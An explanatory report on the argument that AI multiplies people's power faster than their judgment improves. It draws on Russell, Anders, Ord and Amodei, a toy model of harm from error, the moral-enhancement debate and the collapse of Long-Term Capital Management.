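# The gap between AI-amplified capability and human judgment

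## The argument that power grows faster than judgment

Artificial intelligence (AI) allows the people who run governments, companies and laboratories to do more, act faster, and affect more people with each action. Some argue that this is dangerous even when the machines work exactly as intended, because the judgment of the people giving the instructions improves far more slowly than their power grows, so mistakes that used to do limited harm will do a great deal. Others argue that people who gain capability usually come to understand its consequences better, and that this makes them careful. Scientists and philosophers were already debating these positions in the 1920s, and the hydrogen bomb revived the debate in the 1950s.

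The argument about judgment would still apply if researchers solved misalignment, the better-known problem in which an AI system pursues aims its makers never intended. Even if a system does precisely what it is asked, its principal, the person or body whose instructions it carries out, may have asked for the wrong thing.

### Terms

Instrumental capability is what a person or organization can bring about, whatever their aims. Foresight is the ability to predict an action's effects, including side effects. Judgment is the ability to choose well with the information at hand, which includes knowing when to doubt, ask or stop. Values are what a decision-maker cares about, and how much weight they give to other people's losses.

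A man who rents a professional chainsaw gains the capability to fell the thirty-metre beech at the end of his garden, but he can still go wrong in three ways. If he lacks foresight, he does not know that the roots hold up the bank behind his house, and the bank slides after a wet winter. If he knows about the roots but lacks judgment, he sees the wind rising and the trunk leaning towards the road but cuts anyway because the saw is due back at five. If his foresight and judgment are sound but his values are not, he may predict the fall to within a metre, wait for a still morning, and drop the tree on his neighbour's greenhouse because that is cheaper than paying a crew to lower it on ropes. A bigger saw fixes none of these faults, and their remedies differ. A surveyor's report, for example, would have prevented the landslide but not the damage to the greenhouse.

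Amplification is an increase in the number, speed or reach of the actions a principal can take. Separability is the claim that capability can grow without foresight, judgment or values growing with it. The chainsaw example shows that this can happen to one man in one afternoon, which nobody disputes. People disagree about whether it happens routinely in large organizations over years.

### The premises

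The argument has four premises.

1. AI multiplies what principals can do.
2. The foresight, judgment and values of those principals improve more slowly.
3. The harm that an error does grows with the reach of the action.
4. Some harms are permanent, so that no later improvement in judgment repairs them.

If all four claims hold, harm from mistakes will rise as AI spreads, unless something other than the principal's own judgment (a law, a colleague with a veto, the AI system itself) stops the mistakes in time. That rise includes a growing chance of a mistake from which nobody recovers.

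The claim that AI multiplies what people can do rests partly on present use and partly on extrapolation. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, combined two trends: the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the stock of hardware for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would allow about 25 times as many working copies each year. This figure measures available labour, and people with more labour at their command do not automatically get more done, but it gives a rough idea of how fast their capabilities might grow. Nobody has proposed that human judgment improves at anything like that rate.

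The premise that judgment improves more slowly compares rates, so it is compatible with people learning a good deal, but it also proves less than it may seem to. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) express the "capability-control gap" as the difference, over time, between the consequential capabilities of AI systems and society's combined capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt what those systems do. The gap widens if capability grows faster than control, but they point out that this does not establish that control is inadequate, since the safeguards may have started with a wide margin, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the subtraction is shorthand. Their notion of control also covers developers, governments and technical systems together, which is broader than the good sense of any one principal. For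 example, a rash minister surrounded by competent officials and slow procedures may do little damage.

The argument therefore depends heavily on its last two premises, and the one about permanence needs its own evidence each time someone invokes it. Sienicki and Sienicki also insist on this. They argue that the claim that AI could cause severe disruption is weaker than the claim that the disruption would be permanent, and that evidence for one step in a chain of disasters is not evidence for the next.

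### History of the idea

The philosopher Bertrand Russell gave an early version of the modern argument in *Icarus* (1924), where he claimed that science had given communities more power to indulge their collective passions but no more self-control to restrain them. The Austrian philosopher Günther Anders applied the argument to nuclear weapons in *Reflections on the H Bomb* (1956), writing of modern man that "his capacity for action has outgrown his emotional, imaginative, and moral capacities". In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord extended it to every technology that might end human history. He held that humanity is now powerful enough to destroy itself, while its wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applied the argument to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He wrote that humanity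 is about to receive almost unimaginable power and that it is deeply unclear whether its social, political and technological systems are mature enough to use it.

The four agree that something lags behind power, and disagree about what. For Russell it was mainly values. He granted that science helps kindly people to be effective, and thought that for everybody else it "only makes men more cleverly diabolic". His explanation was an evolutionary one. Wolves struggle to find food and need a very insistent hunger; their descendants, domestic dogs, keep the hunger and overeat when they get the chance. Human rivalry, he suggested, likewise suited conditions in which it was hard to satisfy, and industry had removed the difficulty without touching the appetite. He could see no easy way out either. If physiologists discovered an injection that made rulers benevolent, they would have to be benevolent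 already to use it for that purpose, and would otherwise prefer to earn titles by injecting ferocity into recruits. (The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu later took up the same difficulty in earnest.)

Anders located the lag in imagination and feeling. Fuchs's *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* explains Anders's term for it, the "Promethean gap", named after the Titan who gave humans fire. The term means that people can produce effects they can neither picture nor feel. Anders observed that a person can mourn one victim but not a million. He went further than the others and argued that an act is easier to commit when its results exceed the imagination. The inhibitions that normally accompany a foreseeable injury never arise, and a large organization divides the work so finely that each participant sees only a job done conscientiously. If he is right,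 judgment not only lags but deteriorates as reach increases. Anders supported the claim with the extermination camps and the bombing of cities, but these grave examples do not show how common the effect is in ordinary administration. He did not regard the limit as fixed, or at least refused to act as if it were, and called for deliberate exercises to stretch the moral imagination.

Ord says humanity lacks maturity, foresight and coordination. His account adds coordination to the argument, a trait of groups rather than individuals, and a group of sensible people may still fail at it. Amodei also writes more about systems than about individuals. He describes AI as a test of the species even though his company builds it, but he thinks the odds of coming through are good, provided that people act decisively and carefully.

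### The opposing view

Russell was answering *Daedalus*, a more hopeful essay by the Cambridge biochemist Haldane (1924). It described what Russell called an attractive picture of a future in which people use scientific discoveries to promote happiness. The case for optimism now has more support than either man could have given it, and it also rests on four premises.

1. Capability consists largely of knowledge, and knowing how to produce an effect overlaps heavily with knowing what the effect will be.
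2. People who acquire great capability usually acquire a great deal to lose, which gives them reason to be careful.
3. Capability produces wealth and instruments, and these pay for measurement, precaution and repair.
4. AI is itself a means of predicting and checking, so it can raise foresight directly.

On this view, power and judgment usually develop together. An anaesthetist can stop a patient's breathing and knows better than anyone else in the room what happens if it does not restart, because the same training taught both the skill and the caution. It implies that errors become rarer as power grows, and that holding back AI for fear of its power also holds back the foresight that comes with it.

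The past century offers some support for this view. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of its developments includes the atomic bomb and biological weapons, but also game theory, forecasting and a much better understanding of environmental damage. It also includes changes in values, such as decolonisation, the wide acceptance of universal human rights and the movement for animal rights, alongside fascism and Maoism. So people's values can change a great deal within a lifetime, though not necessarily for the better.

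Russell conceded more to the optimists than his conclusion suggests. He wrote that if people acted in the way most likely to achieve what they deliberately want, intelligence would be enough to make the world "almost a paradise", because what benefits one person in the long run mostly benefits others. He gave the example of early Quaker shopkeepers who thought haggling dishonest and charged everyone a fixed price. Customers found this so convenient that the shopkeepers grew rich. A selfish trader could have adopted the same policy for profit, but none was shrewd enough. An optimist can take this as an argument for better forecasting, because a principal who saw his own interest clearly would often behave as if he had better values than he has. Russell's answer was that people who feel an impulse to injure others then persuade themselves that the injury is in their interest, and more information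 does not help because they are no longer consulting it.

Amodei's essay contains arguments for both sides of the dispute. He suggests that the ability to do great harm and the motive to do it may be negatively correlated. Somebody able to release a plague is probably a highly trained molecular biologist with a disciplined character and a promising career, and such people rarely want to kill strangers. Exceptions such as the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who sent bombs and evaded capture for nearly twenty years, are famous because they are rare. This is about as good a case for the optimists' second premise as anyone has made. But Amodei worries that AI breaks the correlation by giving the biologist's skill to someone who never trained and has nothing to lose.

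People who have to learn a capability tend to gain understanding and a stake in the outcome along with it, but those who get it from AI may gain only the power. Amodei has malicious individuals in mind, but the reasoning extends to an honest official who can commission in an afternoon work that once had to pass through fifty specialists, any of whom might have objected. Russell made a similar point in 1924 when he observed that reformers imagine people like themselves will administer the reform, when in fact it passes to the average official. However, AI may also bring an expert's scruples. A system that can work out how to do something can also predict its effects, and its makers can train it to warn or refuse. Whether AI separates power from understanding thus depends on how people build it and whether users heed its warnings. Amodei hopes that AI will help to anticipate the problems it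 creates, but adds that this is not guaranteed.

### A model of harm from error

A little arithmetic shows how much improvement the optimists need. Let the harm that a principal does by mistake in one year be

yearly harm = decisions × error rate × damage per error.

A principal who makes 100 decisions a year and gets 2% of them wrong causes 2 units of harm a year if each error does one unit of damage. Now suppose AI raises the number of decisions tenfold and the damage from each error fivefold.

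| Case | Decisions a year | Error rate | Damage per error | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 2% | 1 | 2 |
| With AI, same error rate | 1,000 | 2% | 5 | 100 |
| With AI, error rate cut to a tenth | 1,000 | 0.2% | 5 | 10 |
| With AI, harm held level | 1,000 | 0.04% | 5 | 2 |

To keep harm at its previous level, the error rate must fall from 2% to 0.04%, or from one decision in 50 to one in 2,500. In general, it must fall by a factor equal to the product of the two multipliers, which here is ten times five, or 50. Even a principal whose judgment became ten times more reliable would do five times as much harm as before. These numbers are invented and settle nothing about the real world, but they show why "people will get better at this too" is an incomplete reply without an estimate of how much better. Financial leverage follows the same pattern, since borrowed money multiplies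 both gains and losses.

The harm described so far allows for recovery, but a single irreversible error can end the whole series of decisions. If each decision carries a probability p of ruin, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one ruin in n decisions is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A p of 0.1% can look negligible in any one decision, but it gives a chance of ruin of about 10% over 100 decisions and 63% over 1,000.

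The pace of decisions affects total risk only if it changes how much the principal can learn along the way. Otherwise, 1,000 decisions carry the same risk whether they take ten years or one. Suppose that the risk of ruin starts at 0.1% per decision and halves every year as institutions mature. At 100 decisions a year, the chance of ever meeting ruin is about 18%. At 1,000 a year it is about 86%, because the principal makes many more decisions before the risk falls. But if the risk instead halves with every 100 decisions, because people learn from practice rather than from the passage of time, the faster principal also faces a chance of about 18%, and acceleration adds no risk. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about which of these assumptions is closer to the truth. People can't practise ruin itself, but they can learn from near misses if they notice them.

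The model's most obvious omission is benefits. The principal who gets 980 of 1,000 decisions right may do far more good than the one who gets 98 of 100 right, and a full accounting could favour the first even with harm at 100 units. The model also leaves out repair. The same technology that enlarges a mistake may help people find and fix it, which would reduce the damage per error.

Assuming that errors are independent is another simplification. Decisions that depend on the same AI model may go wrong together, and Sienicki and Sienicki list shared models and shared infrastructure among the reasons a failure might spread. If a common flaw has a 2% chance each year of spoiling all 100 decisions at once, average harm is still 2 units a year, but it arrives as 100 units about once every 50 years and none in the other years. That is much worse if society can absorb small losses but not large ones.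 Shared risk can, however, make ruin less likely. If 1,000 decisions all depend on a single 0.1% risk, the chance of ruin is 0.1%, compared with 63% if the risks were independent.

Finally, the model assumes that AI doesn't affect the error rate, which the optimists deny. AI advisers might lower it a lot, though haste or the numbness that Anders described might raise it.

### A century in a decade

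The best-known argument that haste will be a problem is a thought experiment by MacAskill and Moorhouse. They ask the reader to imagine all the scientific, technical and political developments from 1925 to 2025 compressed into the decade after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who dissuaded his submarine's captain from firing a nuclear torpedo, has less than an hour to do it.

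They cite Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the negotiations. He believed that if the Americans had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

The danger arises when technology speeds up and the people dealing with it do not. If every process in the world ran ten times faster, including thought and conversation, the same events would occur in the same order and nobody would notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an equivalent case of unequal acceleration, in which the century takes its full hundred years but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. People would face the same inventions and emergencies with a tenth of the usual time to understand them, and would be more likely to make a serious blunder.

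The example of the sleepers illustrates the argument more accurately than the missile crisis does. The pace of the real crisis depended largely on two governments deliberating and waiting for each other's replies, and faster technology would not have made Khrushchev think faster. A 31-hour crisis becomes realistic only where machines force the tempo, or where one side believes the other can act before the talking is finished. The comparison fits slower matters, such as regulation, with little adjustment, because institutions keep to fixed timetables (the sociologist William Ogburn's general term for such delay is "cultural lag"). MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine during the pandemic almost a month after the companies had announced their trial results. The delay was possibly due in part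 to the requirement that the agency give at least fifteen days' public notice of such meetings.

They think the scenario is likely, not merely conceivable. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year and that the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster, so the combined total will rise sharply once the two are of similar size. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could then move very quickly, but drug development would speed up much less because it has to wait for slow and expensive experiments. All of this depends on trends that may not last, and on the assumption that more research labour yields proportionate progress, which is open to question.

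They accept that AI advisers might help decision-makers significantly, but argue that human decision-making would still struggle to keep up, because human brains and institutional schedules would limit its pace and learning by trial and error over a lifetime would be too slow. They also argue that some remedies, such as agreeing to share power or reforming slow institutions, are feasible only if people begin on them before the acceleration starts. They explicitly do not claim that faster progress would be worse than progress at the usual rate, and say it could bring enormous benefits, including better collective decision-making.

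## The dispute over making people cleverer without making them better

Philosophers have examined separability most closely in a bioethics dispute about enhancing people with drugs and genetic changes. By the late 2000s, animal experiments suggested that both could improve memory, and it seemed that medicines for Alzheimer's disease and attention disorders might help healthy people learn. Bioethicists call improving people's thinking in these ways cognitive enhancement. They use the term moral enhancement for improving people's motives or conduct, perhaps also with drugs. The dispute began over whether it is safe to make people cleverer without making them better, and soon turned to whether that is possible.

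### The argument of 2008

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu opened the dispute in 2008 with a five-step argument. The bioethicist John Harris quoted all five steps in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) before attacking them.

1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing a comparable amount of good.
2. As science advances, small groups and even individuals become able to harm millions, and cognitive enhancement would speed science up.
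3. In a huge population some people are bound to want to do such harm, unless moral enhancement is very widespread.
4. No moral enhancement of the necessary strength exists, and none is likely soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and faster progress worse still, until effective moral enhancement arrives.

The third step of the argument depends on the size of the population. Suppose one adult in ten million wanted to commit mass murder. A world of six billion adults would contain 600 such people, and a treatment that reformed nine in ten of them would leave 60. Harris objected that moral enhancement could at best reduce malevolence, while the argument treats even a few malevolent people as an unacceptable risk. The objection is fair against any promise to eliminate the danger, but cutting the number of would-be killers from 600 to 60 would still reduce it.

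The argument also needs a premise about motivation that the five steps leave out. If knowing the right thing to do made people do it, as Plato thought, then cognitive enhancement might cure the malice it would otherwise equip. Persson and Savulescu reject Plato's view. They hold that the core of morality is altruism and a sense of justice, that both have a biological basis, and that drugs or genetic treatment might one day strengthen them. If such treatment proved safe and effective, they wrote, it should be compulsory. (Russell's difficulty about benevolent rulers applies here too.)

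Several critics took the argument to conclude that cognitive enhancement should wait for moral enhancement. The fifth step is weaker, because progress can be worse in one respect and still better overall, but the 2008 article lends itself to the stronger reading. Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, quote it as giving a reason "not to support cognitive enhancement in the foreseeable future". Persson and Savulescu, in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2013), denied that they had ever recommended a halt and asked why humanity could not have both. The difference between the two readings matters a good deal for policy but less for separability, which both assume.

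### Harm and benefit

The 2008 article supported its first step with the Virginia Tech shootings of 2007, in which a student with two handguns killed 32 people, most of them within minutes. The article claimed that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives in the same time. Harris called this "manifestly absurd". He cited Jasper Schuringa, an airline passenger who in 2009 overpowered a man trying to set off a bomb on a flight carrying 290 people. Giving 32 children polio vaccine on sugar lumps does not take long either. The vaccine took years of research to develop, but the handgun was also the product of centuries of gunmaking. His largest example was smallpox, which by one estimate killed 300 to 500 million people in the twentieth century. Its eradication is permanent, so it continues to save lives every year.

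Persson and Savulescu replied that they had been talking about opportunities to kill and to save lives. Anyone who drives in a town could kill several people by steering into a crowd. Hardly anyone gets the chance to save as many, because those people must already be in danger and the rescuer must happen to be in the right place. They granted that a person in a rich country could save over a thousand lives through a lifetime of donations, but only because the world is so unequal and other people have already built efficient aid agencies. As for smallpox, eradication took a worldwide programme ten years, while a deliberate release of the virus could kill on the same scale much faster and with less medical knowledge.

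They compared a human life to a house of cards, because it lasts only while countless conditions all hold, and removing any one of them is enough to end it. A killer therefore takes away a person's whole future, while a rescuer secures one condition on one occasion. The same is true of humanity, since a superpower could use its nuclear weapons to make worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever, which they call Ultimate Harm, but nobody can guarantee that such life will continue for ever.

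Harris was asking how much good an act can do once the means are in place, while his opponents were asking how often, and with how little help, a person can act at all. The opponents' premise is convincing for a lone attacker. It is less convincing for a government, which already has vaccination services and fire brigades and can save thousands of people by funding them. The premise is also weaker where there are backups, such as a person's second kidney or a hospital's spare generators.

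The 2008 argument was about malice, whereas the worry about AI and judgment is mostly about people who mean no harm. Harris raised a version of this objection, arguing that moral enhancement would do little about stupidity or negligence. He quoted the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a global village will have its global village idiots. Persson and Savulescu replied that they had only called moral enhancement necessary for safety, not sufficient.

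In *On the Prospects of Longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) extend their argument to harm done without malice. William MacAskill had argued for optimism about the long-term future because people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. Persson and Savulescu agree with that observation but don't think it justifies optimism. They argue that people favour themselves and those close to them, so they harm strangers as a means to some smaller benefit or as a side effect of it, and that people also cause harm by mistake. A complex system can go badly in many more ways than it can go well, so unintended effects are more likely to be harmful than helpful, and advanced technology spreads them further than anyone can easily foresee.

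This supports the claim that harm from error grows with the reach of the action. But it treats an unintended effect rather like a random blow, when people who introduce a new technique can watch for unintended effects and reverse some of them. Persson and Savulescu also now say that cognitive enhancement may be necessary alongside moral enhancement, to help people predict the consequences of their actions. That adds foresight to this report's list of things that lag and concedes something to Harris.

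### Knowing what is right and doing it

Harris's most direct challenge to separability is his claim that moral improvement is largely cognitive. He argued that prejudice usually rests on false beliefs about a group or reckless generalisation from a few cases, and is seldom a brute reaction like a fear of spiders. Evidence and reasoning can therefore correct both errors. He also argued that education, public disapproval, new knowledge and legislation had reduced racism dramatically within a century, and that no drug had a comparable record. He thought science and education were the only proven form of moral enhancement.

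Persson and Savulescu agreed that argument helps against racism but doubted that it removes the underlying hostility. They suspected that tolerance is often superficial and breaks down when resources become scarce, citing the 1990s violence in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. They argued that more knowledge can't be the whole remedy for people who already know what is right and don't do it.

Harris conceded that people often fail to act on what they know, writing that "we know how lamentably bad we are at doing what we know we should". He also valued this gap between knowing the good and doing it. He called it "a region entirely inhabited by freedom", because he thought an act shows virtue only if the person could have done otherwise, and he feared that moral enhancement would close it by force. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* answers with a dilemma. If people can be free even when their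 choices are fully determined, a treatment that makes them choose well more often takes away none of their freedom. If they can't, no treatment can fully determine their choices, and their freedom limits what the treatment can do. On either view of freedom, anyone who holds that a free choice lies between knowing the good and doing it has accepted that a person can know the good without doing it.

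The history of racism is also weaker evidence for Harris's view than it seems. Two of the four causes he lists, public disapproval and legislation, can restrain conduct without improving anybody's beliefs or motives. This offers some hope that institutions can make up for the failings of individuals, but it doesn't show that people grow kinder as they learn more. The philosopher Tom Douglas, whose proposals Harris had also criticised, added in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* that emotions can be altered directly even when they contain beliefs and are partly caused by them.

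Some experimental evidence links thinking and conduct. *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* (Pavarini, McKeown and Singh, 2018) reviews studies in which people short of sleep cheated more on a trivia test, and people who had practised calming and focusing their minds were more likely to give up a seat to a stranger in pain. In another experiment, participants read colour words printed in mismatched colours, a task meant to tire their self-control, and then cheated more in an economic game. This last result calls for caution, because psychologists have had trouble reproducing the finding that self-control runs down with use. Pavarini and colleagues do not claim that the link is uniform, and mention that exceptionally gifted people sometimes behave very badly. Even if every result holds, the studies mostly show that people live up to their standards less well when tired or distracted, and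 being well rested does not give a dishonest person better standards.

### The science that moral enhancement needs

Fenton (2010), in *The Perils of Failing to Enhance*, based her main objection on the fact that biological moral enhancement can't protect anybody until it is invented. Inventing it would need large scientific advances, which cleverer scientists would probably make sooner. So continuing cognitive enhancement gives malevolent people better weapons, but slowing it delays moral enhancement. She described the position as "damned if you do, damned if you don't". According to *The Current Debate*, Persson and Savulescu's first reply to her was largely successful but left this point unanswered. By 2013 they had adopted the point. They wrote that since moral enhancement was urgent and depended on science, it would hardly be coherent for them to put on hold the cognitive enhancement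 that might deliver it in time.

Fenton also thought that they had underestimated the benefits of progress. They had compared it to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, which it would be "almost crazy" to enter. In expected value, the ticket is worth buying only if the prize is worth more than half of what the player owns, because 2% of the prize has to exceed 1% of everything. Further progress may add little for somebody already healthy and comfortable, but Fenton replied that a great many people live with disease, disability or crop failure and could gain enormously. Cleverer scientists might even find a way to reverse climate change before it is too late, so refusing the ticket could also carry a risk of losing everything.

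Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2023), tried to avoid the difficulty by introducing the enhancements in stages. Cognitive enhancers would first be regulated and given only to researchers trying to develop moral enhancement. Once moral enhancement was safe and effective, members of the public could have cognitive enhancers too, provided that they accepted moral enhancement first. The plan is in effect a rule for keeping values ahead of capability, but its first stage relies on regulators to recognise which researchers are trustworthy without moral enhancement, and on those researchers to use their new abilities only for the permitted purpose.

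### Derek, Matilda and wisdom

Carter and Gordon make a more basic objection to separability. They argue that enhancing something means aiming to make it flourish by its own standard, so cognitive enhancement must aim at a flourishing mind. Persson and Savulescu had in effect treated a flourishing mind as one that knows a great deal. Carter and Gordon invented two characters to show that this leaves something out.

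Derek memorises sports statistics. The hobby now takes up almost all his time, his relationships have suffered, and he is too ignorant of everything else to make informed everyday decisions. He knows more facts than most people but lacks practical wisdom, the knowledge of how to live well. Matilda knows a lot of science and mathematics and wants other people to accept her. She asks a popular newspaper columnist for advice and follows all of her long list of instructions, without ever considering why any of them might be true or how they fit together. Carter and Gordon grant that Matilda now knows how to live well, but say she lacks theoretical wisdom, a deep understanding of things that matter.

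Carter and Gordon then argue that wisdom is a moral good as well as an intellectual one. People can't live well without knowing how, and nearly everyone who writes about wisdom thinks it is incompatible with wickedness. If so, making people wiser makes them morally better, and cognitive enhancement, properly understood, is safer than Persson and Savulescu feared. Carter and Gordon also argue that improving people's moral emotions means improving some of their thinking, since gratitude includes a judgment that someone has done you a favour, and anger a judgment that someone has wronged you.

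This is a good account of what to want from an education, but it is less reassuring about safety. A pill that sharpened a poisoner's memory and concentration would fall short of Carter and Gordon's ideal, but the poisoner could still use it. Making wisdom the aim of enhancement doesn't ensure that enhancement produces it. The claim that wisdom excludes wickedness is also partly a matter of definition, and Dennis Whitcomb, the philosopher they cite for the near-consensus, does not share it. Derek is an example of knowledge growing without wisdom.

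Carter and Gordon call it obviously implausible that cognitive enhancement is sufficient for moral enhancement, and they agree that intellectual advances call for caution when no moral advance accompanies them. Their practical advice, which applies to software as well as to drugs, is to drop the two labels and ask what else each proposed enhancement would do, whether it would lead people to treat each other better or worse, and whether it would raise the risk of destructive technology.

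### Ability that sits in a tool

Carter and Gordon were discussing changes to a person, whereas an AI system can make a new ability available to a person without changing him. Some definitions of enhancement cover both. Bostrom and Roache (2009), in *Smart Policy*, count improvements to "internal or external information processing systems" as cognitive enhancement, which seems to include a laptop. *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* considers spectacles and a personal assistant who handles all the paperwork, and observes that every tool would be an enhancement unless the term requires a change inside the person.

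The difference is decisive for the argument about wisdom. Suppose a drainage engineer asks an AI system for the cheapest way to dry out a marsh and gets a workable design in a minute. She may know no more than before about where the water will go. Carter and Gordon's argument does not imply that she has become wiser. They even concede that understanding can help people do good but is no more a moral good in itself than equipment is.

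Matilda is in much the same position as the engineer, and her story would hardly change if a chatbot replaced the columnist. She does well as long as the advice is sound and covers the situation. Carter and Gordon are willing to credit her with practical wisdom, which seems generous because she can't tell when an instruction is mistaken or what to do when two of them conflict. An official who follows a machine's recommendations without knowing the reasons for them has the same weakness, and his mistakes affect more people.

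A tool that warns or refuses can still make up for some of what its user lacks. It might also question the engineer until she works out the danger for herself; Gordon and Ragonese list "Socratic AI" among the technologies that could contribute to moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu once imagined an extreme case of refusal, the God Machine, a computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents those that would lead to atrocities. Their *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) argues that it would leave people extensive freedom and that protecting victims justifies the restriction. The machine would not improve anyone's character, and its value would depend on the judgment and values of whoever decided what counts as an atrocity.

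The original 2008 argument carries over from drugs to AI tools better than the objection from wisdom does. *The Epidemiology of Moral Bioenhancement* quotes Savulescu and Persson as saying that moral enhancement must balance the growth that technology brings in "our powers of action". That claim applies whether the power comes from a better memory or from a computer.

### How often capability and values come apart

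Nobody in this debate claims that capability always brings good values. Harris accepts that people can have weak wills, Carter and Gordon reject the idea that cleverness is enough, and some people in history have foreseen a harm and gone ahead anyway. Persson and Savulescu, in turn, accept that education can improve people. How often people in power are capable but lack good values is a question of evidence, which philosophers can't answer with invented characters.

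There is little evidence about frequency in the debate. Persson and Savulescu think morality has improved little since Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates compared with technology, and Harris points to the decline of racism, but neither side offers a measurement. The most useful number comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Persson and Savulescu quote. He estimated that if the wars of the twentieth century had killed the same share of the population as wars in a typical tribal society, they would have killed two billion people instead of 100 million.

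Other scholars dispute how violent tribal societies typically were, but if the estimate is roughly right, it favours the optimists. Twentieth-century armies had far deadlier weapons but killed a twentieth as large a share of the population as tribal warfare did, so whatever restrained them more than made up for the deadlier weapons. Persson and Savulescu reply that one outbreak of violence could now end all life on Earth. No past war was of that kind, so an average of past wars cannot rule one out and is very little help in estimating how likely one is.

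## Long-Term Capital Management and the arithmetic of leverage

Finance is a rare field in which amplification can be measured exactly. Leverage is the ratio of a fund's assets to its own capital. If a fund holds $25 of assets for every $1 of capital, a 1% change in the value of its assets changes its capital by 25%. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund, borrowed on roughly that scale and lost almost all its capital in 1998. Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds open only to institutions and wealthy people. John Meriwether, a well-known bond trader from Salomon Brothers, founded LTCM in 1994. His partners included a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve Board and the economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the Nobel prize in 1997 for their work on pricing options.

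### The strategy

LTCM looked for pairs of investments whose prices had drifted apart and bet that the prices would converge. William McDonough (1998), president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gave Congress an example. Companies pay more interest on their bonds than the US Treasury does. When the gap between the two rates was wider than in recent years, LTCM might buy corporate bonds and sell Treasury bonds short, which means borrowing them, selling them and buying them back later. A general rise in interest rates would hurt one side of the trade and help the other, so the fund's profit depended mainly on whether the gap narrowed.

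*Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a study by the General Accounting Office, Congress's investigative agency, sorted these trades into types, some safer than others. The safest paired near-perfect substitutes whose values should converge by a known date, such as an older and a newer two-year Treasury note. Others paired securities that were merely similar and might take 20 or 30 years to converge. A third type would pay off reliably only if a mathematical model of prices was correct.

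The gaps were small, so the fund needed leverage to make the profits worth having. At 25 to 1, a gain of 1% on assets is a gain of 25% on capital, before interest. LTCM earned its investors about 40% in 1995, about 40% again in 1996 and 17% in 1997. At the end of 1997 it returned $2.7 billion to them, which cut its capital by over a third, but it apparently kept its positions as large as before. Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, said in *Private-sector refinancing of the large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management* (1998) that competitors had copied the fund's trades and narrowed the gaps, and that the fund borrowed more heavily to make up for the smaller profits.

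GAO's figures make the decision to return $2.7 billion to investors look less reckless. Leverage was 28 to 1 at the end of 1997, about the same as in the two previous years. Had the fund kept the money, the ratio would have been about 18 to 1. The partners were restoring a level of borrowing that had worked well for them, at a time when their trades had become less profitable.

### August and September 1998

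LTCM's losses began before the August crisis. In July, Salomon closed its own bond arbitrage unit and started selling some of its positions, which pushed prices further apart and hurt LTCM. By the end of the month the fund's capital had fallen to $4.1 billion. On 17 August the Russian government devalued the rouble and suspended payments on some of its debts, and investors around the world sold risky assets to buy safe ones. The price gaps that LTCM had expected to narrow widened almost everywhere at once. The fund lost $550 million on 21 August alone.

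*Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999), the fullest official account, puts the fund's August loss at $1.8 billion, or 44% of its capital. LTCM still had more than $125 billion of assets at the end of the month, so an investor who had held the same portfolio without borrowing would have lost only about 1.4%.

At leverage of 25 to 1, a 4% fall in assets wipes out the capital. By the end of August, losses had reduced the fund's capital to $2.3 billion, which raised its leverage to about 54 to 1 even though it had not borrowed more to increase it. A further fall of less than 2% would have wiped out the remaining capital. Selling assets would have reduced the risk, but the fund's positions were so large that selling quickly would have pushed prices down further. Meanwhile, the firms on the other side of its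 trades revalued them every day and demanded as much collateral as they could get.

LTCM's partners spent weeks looking for new investors and found none. On Sunday 20 September, officials from the New York Fed and the Treasury visited the fund's offices in Connecticut and discovered that its positions were far larger than other traders had imagined. The fund lost another $500 million the next day. On 23 September Goldman Sachs, Berkshire Hathaway and the insurer AIG offered to buy the fund and gave it until 12:30 that afternoon to answer. LTCM told GAO that it could not legally accept without approvals it had no time to obtain. That evening 14 banks and securities firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90% of the fund. McDonough had brought the main creditors together, but no public money went into the rescue. The partners' own stake, worth about $1.6 billion at the start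 of the year, had fallen to $30 million by November.

### Ordinary mistakes

The President's Working Group concluded that some of the models used by LTCM and its lenders appeared flawed. It warned against judging risk from very recent prices alone, because a calm period makes large shocks look less likely than they are. The fund had also overestimated how well it had spread its risks. It traded in many countries, but in most of them it was making much the same bet, that the extra return investors demanded for holding risky or hard-to-sell assets would shrink.

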